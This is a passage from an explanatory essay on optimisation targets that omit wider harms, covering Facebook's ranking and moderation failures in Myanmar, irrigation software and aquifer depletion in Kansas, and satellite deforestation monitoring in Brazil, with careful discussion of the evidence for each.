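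There is also reason to think much of the hatred would have spread without engagement ranking. By the end of 2017 the commander-in-chief's page had 1.3 million followers and his office's page had 2.7 million. A feed in date order would still have shown their posts to many people. In 2017 chain messages warning Buddhists of attacks by Muslims, and Muslims of attacks by Buddhists, spread across the country through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service, where users forward messages themselves and no feed ranks them.

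Ranking probably increased the reach of hateful posts. These posts drew the kinds of responses that raised a post's ranking, and the company later reduced the reshare boost in Myanmar as a precaution. But the size of the increase is unknown. Amnesty concluded that ranking substantially raised the risk of mass violence, but it inferred this mainly from how the system worked elsewhere.

### What moderation missed

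Facebook's failure to moderate posts is much better documented. Frenkel and Kang report that in April 2018, eight months after the massacres began, Facebook had five Burmese speakers to moderate posts for 18 million users. The company told American senators that it had added "dozens" over two years. Six Rohingya refugees told Amnesty that they had reported hateful posts and that Facebook either ignored the reports or found no violation. One had made more than 100 reports since 2014.

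In June 2017 Victoire Rio, who worked at a technology centre in Yangon, told visiting Facebook staff that the reporting system was failing. They replied that reviews took six hours on average. Her colleagues tested this and found that most reported posts waited more than 48 hours, if anyone reviewed them at all. The UN mission also reported a post, which identified a human rights worker as a traitor and drew comments calling for his death. Facebook rejected the report four times and removed the post weeks later, after the mission contacted someone it knew at the company.

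Automatic detection was little better. Before any user complained, Facebook's software had found only 13% of the hate speech that the company acted on in Myanmar in the last three months of 2017. One obstacle was that most people there typed Burmese in Zawgyi, a character encoding that Facebook's tools handled badly.

A ranking system that cannot represent hostility depends entirely on moderators to remove it. Moderators removed some of it in the United States, but Facebook ran the same kind of optimiser in Myanmar with almost no moderators. Managers made that decision, and if they had hired a hundred Burmese-speaking moderators in 2014, the feed would have been less dangerous with no change to its formula.

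### Experiments on ranked feeds

Researchers can't repeat the events of 2017 with a different feed, but they have tested how changing people's feeds affects them. The largest experiments took place around the American election of 2020, with Meta's cooperation. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a feed in date order for three months. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users given the date-ordered feed spent much less time on the sites. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, did not measurably change.

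Two companion experiments, each with about 23,000 Facebook users, also lasted three months. One removed reshared posts and the other cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, but neither reduced polarisation.

The timing of these studies drew criticism. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (2024), Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election. They estimated that the share of misinformation in the news users saw fell by at least 24% during the experiment. The ranked feed being tested was therefore unusually toned down, and the experiment may have understated the normal version's effects.

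Later experiments on X, run without the company's help, did find effects. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hatred or contempt for democracy, then moved them up or down the feed for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to roughly three years of change in American attitudes.

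The effect is small, though it took only ten days. The experiment also didn't compare engagement ranking with date order. It added to the ranking a measure of hostility, which an engagement target leaves out, and showed that this is technically feasible and changes how people feel.

In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its date-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. People who switched the ranking off did not move back. The ranking had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the date-ordered feed.

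That asymmetry is another possible explanation for the 2020 results. Most of Guess's participants had used ranked feeds for years, so three months without them might not have reversed whatever effect the feeds had already had.

### Why Myanmar could be different

The participants in these experiments all lived in a country with many other sources of news. In Myanmar, the UN mission wrote, for most users "Facebook is the Internet", so a person who read there that Muslims were arming themselves had few other places to check the claim. The campaign also lasted five years, while the longest experiment lasted three months.

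Experiments of this kind measure average attitudes, but violence depends on extreme ones. If willingness to join an attack followed a bell curve and only people three standard deviations above the average would join, about 27,000 of 20 million users would do so. A feed that made everyone more willing by a tenth of a standard deviation, a shift few surveys would detect, would raise that number to about 37,000. These figures are invented, and real attitudes may not follow this curve, but a feed could have almost no effect on the average attitude and still seriously increase the number of people willing to join an attack.

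An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people also can't show how publishers would respond if everyone's feed changed. The Polish party would not have altered its posts if only a few volunteers with a browser extension had seen a different feed.

Some evidence on whether Facebook contributes to violence comes from Germany. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with more Facebook users, and that local internet outages weakened this relationship. They could not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the posts themselves. The effect might also be weaker in Myanmar, because an army that has already planned an operation may carry it out whatever people see online.

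### What corrected it, and what could not be corrected

The correction lag began no later than the Mandalay riots of July 2014. On 27 August 2018, just over four years after the riots and a year after the massacres, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act" and banned the commander-in-chief, along with pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed. By November it had 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, and of the hate speech it acted on, its software found 63% before anyone complained. These remedies were not difficult, but Facebook introduced them only after the UN's investigators had embarrassed it.

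Advertisers had little influence over Facebook, even though they provided nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020. In July that year, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on the platform to protest against hate speech in the United States. But Facebook had millions of smaller advertisers, and its revenue for July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier. Users in Myanmar brought in very little advertising money, so the company had no commercial reason to pay for Burmese moderators.

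Lawsuits have achieved no more for the Rohingya so far. In late 2021 refugees sued Facebook for $150 billion (The Jakarta Post, 2024). A federal judge in California dismissed the case before trial, so no jury has weighed the evidence about ranking. Refugees also complained to the Irish office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Amnesty International reports that Facebook declined a request from Rohingya groups to fund a $1 million education project in the camps.

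American courts disagree about whether a company is responsible for what its ranking promotes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by the Islamic State group in Istanbul argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had helped the group by recommending its material. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", which is the feature that makes them narrow optimisers.

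Section 230, a federal law, also protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 2024 an appeals court in Philadelphia held that the law did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it, because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. In 2025 another appeals court held that the law protected Facebook from the claim that its algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people in a church in Charleston. Plaintiffs have had more success when they challenge addictive design. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million.

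The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that their design and algorithms create, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and public security. They must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

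This would have addressed several failures in Myanmar, since someone would have had to ask in advance what the ranking target left out, and outsiders could have checked the answer. But the companies carry out the first assessment themselves, and enforcement has been slow. The duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other breaches, such as misleading users about which accounts it had verified. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling and personalised recommendations broke the law. A Dutch court acted faster in a case brought by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, ordering Meta in October 2025 to let users in the Netherlands choose a feed without profiling and to stop resetting that choice.

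None of these duties covers users in Myanmar, and the company can reverse its own corrections there. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports that researchers identified 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok in a year of monitoring that international standards allow or require governments to restrict. Of these, 232 were on Facebook. The group warns that reduced moderation could restore the conditions that preceded the atrocities.

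The refugees could in principle go home, so their displacement is less final than the deaths. But the army flattened many of their villages, and the government built security posts and houses for other groups on the land. Nine years later, most of the refugees are still in Bangladesh, where many of their children were born.

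## Efficient irrigation and groundwater depletion

Farmers use irrigation software to decide when and how much to water a field. The software's target concerns only that field, but the water often comes from an aquifer under hundreds of farms. The largest in the United States, the High Plains Aquifer, stretches from South Dakota to Texas, and most of it is known as the Ogallala. It lost about 270 million acre-feet between 1950 and 2015, according to Lambert, Golden and colleagues (2025), in *The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use*. An acre-foot would cover one acre to a depth of one foot. Researchers can study this harm much more closely than the harm in Myanmar, because farmers in Kansas have to report how much water each well pumps.

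### How software schedules water

Many scheduling tools keep a daily account of the water in the soil:

deficit today = deficit yesterday + crop water use − rain − irrigation

The soil water deficit is how far the soil is below the most water it can hold. Irrigation scheduling software estimates crop water use from the weather and the crop's growth stage. In Kansas, a statewide network of stations supplies weather data at any hour, and farmers can read their soil sensors on a phone (K-State Research and Extension, 2021). USDA (2025) describes a trial of soil sensors and a scheduling app called KanSched on farms in south-central Kansas.

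Suppose the farmer doesn't want the deficit to exceed 3 inches. If the soil starts full, corn uses 0.3 inches a day and no rain falls, the software recommends watering after ten days.

A more ambitious program also predicts the yield and looks for the most profitable amount of water. The profit from one acre is

π(w) = p × y(w) − c(w)

where w is the water applied, p is the price of the crop, y(w) is the yield and c(w) is the cost of irrigating. The program adds water until another inch would cost more than the extra grain is worth. The depth of the aquifer affects c(w), because lifting water further takes more energy. But the formula gives no value to water left in the ground for next year or for the farm next door.

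Such a program may still save water. A farmer who irrigates every Friday will sometimes water his fields the day after a storm, and with the program he would know to wait. Whether this helps the aquifer depends on what he does with the water he saves.

### The rebound effect

A rebound effect is a rise in total use of a resource after its use becomes more efficient. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when he noticed that more efficient steam engines had not reduced Britain's demand for coal. Irrigation is more complicated because not all the water a farmer withdraws is consumed. Some seeps back into the ground, where somebody can pump it again. Only the water that evaporates or passes through the crop into the air is lost from the local supply.

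In this invented example, a farmer replaces old sprinklers with efficient ones, then switches to a thirstier and more valuable crop:

| | Pumped | Used by crop | Evaporates | Seeps back | Consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sprinklers | 100 | 72 | 10 | 18 | 82 |
| New sprinklers, same crop | 80 | 72 | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| New sprinklers, thirstier crop | 100 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 95 |

With the same crop, pumping falls by 20 units but consumption falls by only 6, because most of the "wasted" water had been returning to the aquifer. Nebraska Extension (2023) also notes that a smaller share of the water returns underground under efficient irrigation. After the farmer changes crops, the well's meter reads 100 again, but the aquifer loses 13 more units a year than before.

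Economists measure the rebound as

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving in pumping was 20 units. If the farmer had pumped 90 units, the rebound would be 50%. At 100 units the rebound is 100%, and a rebound above 100% means the efficient equipment increased pumping.

### Better nozzles in Kansas

From the late 1990s, state and federal programmes paid Kansas farmers up to 75% of the cost of better irrigation equipment. Many bought dropped nozzles, which hang just above the crop so that less water evaporates or blows away. Engineers rate a standard rotating sprinkler as about 85% efficient and one with dropped nozzles as about 90% efficient.

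Pfeiffer and Lin (2010), in *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?*, studied records from about 20,000 wells a year between 1996 and 2005. Among farmers growing the same crops, those with dropped nozzles pumped no less than those with standard rotating sprinklers. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the nozzles, because farmers who already planned to grow corn may have been more likely to buy them. Pfeiffer and Lin therefore used differences in how much subsidy each county received, assuming that the money affected crops and pumping only by persuading farmers to buy nozzles. They found that the nozzles led farmers to plant more corn and soybeans, which need a lot of water, and estimated the rebound at over 100%, meaning that total pumping rose.

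The paper's main estimate is that a 1% increase in the share of land under dropped nozzles raised the water pumped per farmed acre by 1.7%. An effect this large is hard to believe. The paper equates it to 8,800 extra acre-feet from about 3,300 converted acres in an average county, or 2.7 acre-feet per converted acre, but the average irrigator in the same data applied only about 1.3 acre-feet per acre in total.

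The direction of the effect has better support, though it isn't settled either. Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014), the published version of the study, also found that pumping had increased, partly because farmers changed crops. *Growing farms and groundwater depletion in the Kansas High Plains* found that larger farms pump slightly less with the same equipment, but that they tend to change equipment, which cancels the saving. However, *A Clean SWEEP?* (Picciotto, 2025) reports that the economists Cameron-Harp and Hendricks re-examined the Kansas findings in 2024 and concluded that they may be biased, because the statistical method can mislead when farms respond differently to the same equipment.

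Paying farmers to stop farming some of their land also did little to slow the aquifer's depletion, because they chose their least productive fields, which they had probably not been irrigating (Lin 2013, *Paradox on the plains*).

Rebounds elsewhere can be smaller. Fang, Wu and colleagues, in *Irrigation technology and water rebound in China's agricultural sector*, estimated an average rebound of 70.3% across 30 Chinese provinces between 1998 and 2016, so about 30% of the expected water saving was achieved.

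*The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, 2018) is a short policy article that reviewed earlier research from several countries and made no new measurements. It concluded that more efficient irrigation rarely makes more water available to other users. Irrigation accounts for 70% of the water people extract worldwide, according to the article, so governments have reason to want it to use less. The article recommends that they measure where water goes across a river basin and cap total extraction before they subsidise efficiency. Without these steps, three of the same researchers warn in *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*, rivers and aquifers lose the water that used to drain back into them.

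### Evidence on scheduling software

Unlike a nozzle, scheduling software sets how much water to apply, so results about nozzles may not carry over to it. Picciotto's study is closer to the software case. It examines SWEEP, a Californian programme that has paid for more than 1,100 projects since 2014. These can include soil sensors and weather-based scheduling as well as pumps and drip lines. Picciotto compared farms that received the money with farms that applied and were turned down, using satellite data to estimate how much water their fields consumed.

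On average, the subsidy had no significant effect on crops or water consumption. Projects that installed drip lines or similar equipment reduced consumption, but the other projects increased it by about as much. These mixed sensors with new pumps and solar panels, so the study can't isolate the effect of scheduling. Still, the results cast doubt on the state's estimate that SWEEP saves 144,545 acre-feet a year.

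Field trials are more encouraging. In 2024 a local water authority in Nebraska tested soil sensors and a scheduling tool that combines their readings with satellite images and live weather data. Upper Big Blue NRD's *Less water, similar yield* reports that growers could raise a healthy crop with less water even in a dry year. But a trial like this fixes the field and the crop in advance, which rules out the changes that cause a rebound. It shows that software can save water on a given field. The Californian results leave open whether a farm that is free to plant something else will use less water.

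The water level in the aquifer was also falling long before this software existed. Farmers drained it with ordinary pumps, and each of them could see that the water was running out.

### What refilling an aquifer would take

An aquifer is a layer of rock, sand or gravel with water in the gaps between the grains. Many aquifers also contain clay, and the pressure of the water helps hold the clay's grains apart. If pumping reduces the pressure too far, the grains pack together, the ground above sinks, and the clay stays compacted even when the water returns. Part of California's San Joaquin Valley sank by about 28 feet between 1925 and 1977. In a 2017 study of the southern part of the valley, Ryan Smith and colleagues estimated that compaction between 2007 and 2010 had permanently destroyed storage space equal to 5% to 9% of the groundwater used in that time.

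Even without compaction, refilling can be very slow. Pfeiffer and Lin put the average recharge of the aquifer in Kansas at 1.2 inches of water a year. If 15% of the aquifer's volume is space that can fill and drain, that raises the water table by 8 inches a year. Where the water table has dropped 150 feet, it would take 225 years to recover, even with every pump switched off. David Steward and colleagues estimated in 2013 that refilling a fully depleted aquifer in Kansas would take 500 to 1,300 years. By either figure, the loss is effectively irreversible for the people living there.

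Some depleted aquifers have recovered. The most comprehensive survey, published by Scott Jasechko and colleagues in 2024, used measurements from 170,000 wells in 1,693 aquifers. Water levels were falling by more than half a metre a year in many dry farming regions, and the decline had accelerated over four decades in 30% of the aquifers with long enough records. In 16% of them, an earlier decline had reversed. Bangkok's aquifer recovered after the government restricted pumping and charged for it, and one near Tucson, Arizona, recovered after the authorities brought in water from the Colorado River. Recovery therefore needs a limit on pumping or water from elsewhere, and western Kansas has no large river to draw on.

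### Why higher pumping costs don't stop the decline

As the water table falls, each farmer has to pay more to pump. This economic feedback reaches the software directly through c(w), but it is weak. Based on Lambert and colleagues' engineering figures for a gas-powered pump, a ten-foot drop in the water table adds about 300 cubic feet of gas to the cost of lifting an acre-foot, or $2.40 at an assumed price of $8 per thousand cubic feet. A typical irrigated acre in their data gets about one acre-foot a year, and the corn from an irrigated acre can sell for several hundred dollars.

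Most of the cost also falls on other people. *Optimal and Sustainable Groundwater Use* (2025), a study of the aquifer in Nebraska, describes how a farmer who pumps makes water more expensive for everyone who shares it. Suppose that 50 identical farms share an aquifer, and that pumping one more acre-foot adds $50 to their combined future costs. The farmer who pumps it bears $1 of this, and the other 49 farmers bear the remaining $49. If he leaves the water in the ground, he can't be sure it will still be there next year, because the others can pump it.

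Some economists have argued that this matters less than it seems to. Binghamton University describes the "Gisser and Sanchez Effect", named after a 1980 paper which found that managing an aquifer would make its users hardly any better off. The economist Neha Khanna and a colleague object that such models oversimplify how water moves. A well lowers the water near it more than the water far away, so close neighbours can suffer much more than the average user. The models also mostly count farmers' profits, and leave out streams that dry up or towns that lose their farms. Clark's result on slow-growing stocks also implies that even a sole owner might find it profitable to drain an aquifer that refills this slowly.

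### A limit that farmers chose

Kansas has regulated groundwater since 1945 by giving each user a right to pump a fixed amount a year, but those amounts added up to far more than the aquifer could replace. By the late 1960s the aquifer had declined enough to worry the state's politicians, who created local groundwater districts in 1972 and in 1978 gave the state's chief engineer the power to impose cuts (Lindamood and Sampson, 2026, *Groundwater Regulation and Land Market Outcomes in Irrigated Agriculture*).

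A 2012 law added an option that farmers found easier to accept. Local producers propose a limit, which becomes binding once the state approves it, and they can later reverse it, according to the Kansas Water Office (2017). The first such area, Sheridan 6, began in 2013 and covers 99 square miles in the north-west of the state. About 60 farmers took part. They allowed themselves 55 inches of water per eligible acre over five years, roughly 20% less than they had been using. Within the five years, a farmer can save water in a wet year and use it in a dry one. Meters record what farmers pump, and breaking the rules can cost them $1,000 a day.

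Lambert and colleagues compared Sheridan 6 with wells up to three miles outside its boundary. These are the total amounts pumped, in acre-feet:

| | 2008–2012 | 2013–2017 | 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan 6 | 126,200 | 85,361 | 88,674 |
| Neighbouring wells | 120,231 | 113,924 | 110,593 |

Pumping fell by 32% inside the area in the first five years and by 5% outside it. The severe drought of 2011 inflated the baseline for both groups. After adjusting for rainfall, crops and differences between wells, Lambert and colleagues estimate that the limit reduced pumping by 24% in the first five years and 12% in the next five. The second figure is probably smaller partly because the neighbours adopted their own, looser limit of 76 inches over five years in 2018.

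Bill Golden, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, expected the farmers to lose money, but K-State Research and Extension (2023) reports that he found the opposite. Circle of Blue's *Kansas Farmers Cut Ogallala Water Use* reports his comparison with farmers outside the area, in which the Sheridan farmers' corn yields were 1.2% lower but their cash flow was 4.3% higher because they spent less on inputs. Lambert and colleagues, including Golden, later estimated that pumping costs had fallen by an average of $5.48 an acre, but they could not estimate profits. Land prices don't show whether the limit made farmers better off. Irrigated land in Sheridan 6 sells for about 20% more than similar land outside it, but Lindamood and Sampson attribute this to better land, and only five of the sales they studied took place after the limit began.

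The farmers met the limit partly with the same kind of tools that can cause a rebound. The manager of the groundwater district told Farm Progress that soil moisture sensors had been a big part of it. A binding limit changes what is most profitable. The best amount of water is now the point where

value of the extra grain = cost of pumping + λ

where λ is what the water would be worth if the farmer kept it for a drier week. The aquifer is still missing from the objective, but λ makes a profit-seeking program treat water as scarce.

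It is a little puzzling that this worked so well, because the farmers as a group never used their full allowance. Their collective λ was therefore close to zero, and the formula predicts that a limit nobody reaches should change nothing. The most likely explanation is that many of them had been overwatering in case of a dry spell, and stopped once they had to plan five years ahead. If so, the first cuts were the easiest, and a harsher limit might cost more, as evidence from the Walnut Creek area in central Kansas suggests. The chief engineer imposed cuts there in 1992, and Lindamood and Sampson associate them with a 32% fall in land values, although they had few sales from before the cuts to compare.

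Sheridan 6 has slowed the decline without ending it. The rate of decline dropped by two-thirds in the first five years, according to Circle of Blue, and the water table now falls by about half a foot in a typical year. Lambert and colleagues calculate that holding it steady would require a further cut of nearly 19% in pumping, but don't know whether irrigation would remain profitable. The farmers have renewed the limit until 2027, and Kansas has approved four more such areas. But Sheridan 6 covers less than 0.1% of the aquifer, and its limit came about 40 years after the state first passed a law to counter the decline.

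### Oil and gas

Oil companies use machine learning to interpret surveys of underground rock, decide where to drill and adjust pumps. The target is more oil at a lower cost per barrel, which leaves out the effect on the climate. As with irrigation, a rebound can follow, because cheaper extraction makes it profitable to drill wells that would otherwise lose money. In 2019 ExxonMobil said that using Microsoft's technology in the Permian Basin, an oilfield in Texas and New Mexico, could help raise its output there by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. This was the company's forecast, and some of the extra oil might have replaced oil from elsewhere.

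*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a December 2025 assessment from the German Informatics Society, covers harm from how people use AI across the economy, beyond the electricity and water that the computers need. The causes it lists include rebound effects and path dependency, in which past investment makes it hard to change course. Its three case studies are farming, oil and gas, and waste management.

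The assessment draws on a literature review and six interviews, two for each case study. Schön and colleagues call the interviews illustrative and say they don't establish how common the problem is. This evidence is therefore much weaker than the well records from Kansas, and it can't show how much oil would have stayed in the ground without AI. Legal feedback is also weaker, because few governments cap a company's oil extraction to protect the climate.

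## Satellite monitoring of deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon

Brazil allows landowners in the Amazon to clear at most 20% of a property and uses satellites to catch people who break the rules. People decide to cut and burn the forest, and software mostly monitors the clearing, so the case tests whether automated monitoring can stop thousands of small harms from adding up to a large one.

The people who clear the land also have narrow targets. According to Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, pasture covers 63% of cleared land and crops cover 6%. Some people clear public forest simply to claim the land, then wait for its price to rise. The price of a cow or a plot doesn't reflect the value of the forest's carbon, its species or the rain it helps to produce. Most of the clearing is already illegal, over 90% by officials' estimates, but Brazil lacked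 a way to find the people responsible before they had finished and left.

### PRODES and DETER

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) runs two monitoring systems. PRODES has measured the area cleared each year since 1988 and produces the official figure. DETER, which began in 2004, sends rapid alerts to Ibama, the federal agency that enforces environmental law.

PRODES is slow and precise. Its year runs from August to July, and for most of its history it used dry-season images with pixels 20 to 30 metres wide. Analysts map the patches where old-growth forest is completely gone, and a senior auditor reviews the whole map, according to INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026). Only patches larger than 6.25 hectares count towards the annual figure. That cutoff dates from paper maps at a scale of 1:250,000, on which 6.25 hectares is one square millimetre. Once a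 patch is mapped as cleared, it stays on the map, so PRODES doesn't record a second loss if forest grows back and someone clears it again.

The original DETER was faster but much coarser. Its sensor covered the whole Amazon every day, but each pixel was 250 metres wide and covered 6.25 hectares. The system could detect only clearings larger than 25 hectares, or four pixels. It compared images of the same place from two dates and marked any patch where forest had disappeared. INPE sent the results to Ibama every two weeks at first, and every weekday from 2011.

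Cloud blocked both systems' view of the ground. Between 2000 and 2024, it hid an average of 266,165 km² a year from PRODES, an area larger than the United Kingdom, according to INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025).

### From an alert to a penalty

An alert only marks a location on a map, and it has no effect until somebody acts on it. Ibama sends a team to the site, and if the officers find illegal clearing and can identify someone responsible, they normally issue a fine. They can also embargo the land, which bans production there, and seize or destroy machinery.

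Officers have to arrive while the clearing is under way if they are to destroy the machinery, because people take expensive tractors out of the forest once the work is finished. Before DETER, Ibama relied on its own intelligence and a telephone hotline, and its officers often arrived too late.

Fines are the most common penalty but probably not the most effective. Offenders can appeal for years, and estimates generally suggest that Ibama eventually collects well under a tenth of the money. Suppose the fine is 5,000 reais a hectare, Ibama catches a quarter of all clearing, and it collects 5% of what it charges. The expected cost of clearing a hectare is then 5,000 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 62.50 reais, or about $12, which is tiny compared with the value of new pasture.

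An embargo is harder to ignore, because Ibama publishes a list of embargoed land that banks and buyers, including soy traders, can check. Since 2008, farmers in the Amazon have also had to show that they comply with environmental law to get rural credit, although small producers are partly or wholly exempt.

### Using clouds to measure the effect

It is hard to show that enforcement works because officers go where forest is being cleared. A simple comparison finds no relationship between fines in one year and clearing in the next, but that could be true even if fines reduce clearing.

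Assunção and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in cloud cover. When cloud hides a municipality, DETER issues no alerts there, Ibama sends fewer officers, and people can clear forest at less risk. Nobody in the municipality controls the cloud cover, so these differences are close to an experiment.

The study covers 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. When cloud cover was ten percentage points higher, Ibama issued 5.6% fewer fines that year, and more clearing followed the next year. From these two relationships, the study estimates that increasing monitoring and enforcement by 50% reduces a municipality's clearing by 25%. The average municipality had about 10 fines and 13 km² of clearing a year, so the increase in officers' presence that accompanies five more fines would save about 3 km² of forest.

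Clouds bring rain, and wet forest is harder to burn, so the study controls for rainfall and temperature. Two further checks support its conclusion. Cloud cover in a later year had no relationship with clearing in an earlier one, and before DETER existed, cloud cover mostly had no relationship with the following year's clearing. This is fairly convincing evidence that enforcement worked, but it can't show whether people cleared less because they feared being caught or because they had their tractors confiscated.

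The study's most dramatic estimate deserves less confidence. It is that people would have cleared 338,000 km² between 2007 and 2016 with no monitoring or enforcement, almost five times the 69,500 km² they actually cleared. That averages 33,800 km² a year, more than in any single year since measurements began. The estimate assumes that each fine removed has the same effect, all the way down to zero fines. The study also estimates that people would have cleared 279,000 km² if Ibama had carried on as it did before DETER, which is still a decade of clearing at roughly the 2004 peak rate.

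Even so, the policy looks cheap. If the true saving were only a tenth of the larger estimate, the combined budgets of Ibama and INPE would come to about $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide emissions avoided.

### Alerts in other tropical countries

GLAD, a free alert service that the University of Maryland developed, started in 2016 with 30-metre pixels. Fanny Moffette, an economist then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and three co-authors studied its effect in 22 tropical countries. The availability of alerts alone made no difference. But in Africa, forests in areas where an organisation had subscribed to the alerts became 18% less likely to be lost, compared with the average for 2011 to 2016. The University of Maryland estimates the reduction in forest loss at about 495 km² a year.

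The study found no robust effect in South America or Asia. *Subscriptions to satellite alerts linked to decreased deforestation in Africa* (Hamilton, 2021) reports two possible reasons from Moffette. Countries such as Peru and Indonesia already had monitoring systems, so GLAD added less there, and Colombia and Venezuela, which made up a large part of the sample, had serious political unrest. Both are plausible, but Moffette offered them after seeing the results. The organisations that subscribed may also have been the most determined to protect their forests, in which case some of the 18% is due to them and not to the alerts.

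### Clearings too small to detect

After DETER began, the typical clearing in Brazil shrank. *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size* (Assunção, Gandour and colleagues, 2015) reports that patches under 25 hectares, which DETER could not detect, made up less than a quarter of the area cleared in 2002 and more than half by the early 2010s. Landowners may have learned the detection limit and kept each clearing below it. For example, a rancher who wanted 100 hectares of pasture could clear five separate 20-hectare patches.

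The share of clearing in small patches could also have risen without any evasion. If enforcement stops large clearings and misses small ones, the small ones make up more of what remains. PRODES recorded about 21,700 km² of clearing in 2002 and 4,571 km² in 2012, so the total area in small patches probably fell by about half, from around 5,000 km² to 2,500 km². Widespread splitting of large clearings would have tended to increase that area.

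The 2015 paper used property records from two states to find out who was clearing the forest. In Pará, small farms accounted for a growing share of the clearing. Their owners had always cleared mostly small patches, which DETER could not detect. In Mato Grosso, the share from small farms stayed constant while patches shrank, as would happen if large landowners split their clearing into smaller patches. But small farmers there had also been clearing large patches, so DETER may have restrained small and large landowners equally.

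Small clearings also became more common outside Brazil. According to the University of Leeds' *Rise of small scale deforestation across the Amazon*, the number of new clearings under one hectare rose by a third from 2001–2007 to 2008–2014 across the nine Amazon countries, of which DETER covers only Brazil.

The best evidence for evasion concerns PRODES, whose maps the government began using in 2008 to identify offenders and restrict credit in the worst areas. In *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?*, Richards, Arima and colleagues (2016) compared PRODES with a global set of forest-loss data not used in enforcement. Until 2008 the two roughly agreed, at about 19,000 km² and 20,000 km² a year. From 2009 to 2013, PRODES recorded about 5,000 km² a year and the global data about 10,000 km². The gap was widest in northern Mato Grosso and north-eastern Pará, where land was valuable and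 many owners had hired mapping experts who would have known what PRODES ignored. Richards and colleagues estimate that PRODES missed nearly 9,000 km² of deforestation because people were avoiding detection.

If they are right, PRODES became a worse measure of clearing once the government began using it to punish people, which is another example of Goodhart's law. They expected the problem to grow as enforcement tightened, and recommended separate systems for measuring clearing and policing it.

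Bustamante, Valeriano and colleagues, some of them INPE staff, called the analysis biased and not very robust in *Are Brazil deforesters avoiding detection?* (2017). Richards, Cohn and colleagues defended it in *Enforcement Evasion Highlights Need for Better Satellite‐Based Forest Governance* (2017). The two datasets measure different things. The global data include losses of regrown forest, and the laboratory that produces them changed its method for the years after 2010, which may explain part of the gap. In the global data, clearing in patches under 6.25 hectares also seems to have stayed fairly steady at 5,000 to 6,000 km² a year, which looks more like clearing that the monitoring never affected than clearing that people moved to avoid it. Some evasion is likely, but its scale is uncertain, and even the global data show total clearing falling by half.

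INPE responded with better sensors. In the mid-2010s it moved DETER to satellites with pixels about 60 metres wide, which can detect clearings of roughly three hectares. PRODES now combines sharper images with radar, which works through cloud, and in 2024 and 2025 it observed all of its priority areas. It maps clearings down to one hectare, but its annual figure still includes only those above 6.25 hectares, to stay comparable with earlier years. INPE's *Uso de dados Prodes para avaliar conformidade ambiental* (2026) also advises against using the smaller patches in the Amazon to judge whether a landowner has obeyed the law.

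### The same satellites under different governments

DETER's alerts continued as before after Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019. He disputed the figures when they rose, and that August the government dismissed INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão. It also abandoned the action plan that had coordinated efforts against deforestation since 2004. Climate Policy Initiative's *Brazil Knows What To Do To Fight Deforestation* (2019) warned that a proposed 50% cut to the budget for monitoring and enforcement could increase clearing by 45%.

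Fines lost almost all their effect. From October 2019, offenders did not have to pay until officials had offered them a "conciliation" hearing, and Human Rights Watch reported in May 2020 that officials had held only five. Ibama also issued fewer fines while clearing increased.

These are PRODES figures for years ending in July:

| Year | Area cleared (km²) |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 |
| 2012 | 4,571 |
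| 2018 | 7,536 |
| 2019 | 10,129 |
| 2020 | 10,851 |
| 2021 | 13,038 |
| 2022 | 11,594 |
| 2023 | 9,064 |
| 2024 | 6,518 |
| 2025 | 5,796 |
| 2026 | 3,335 |

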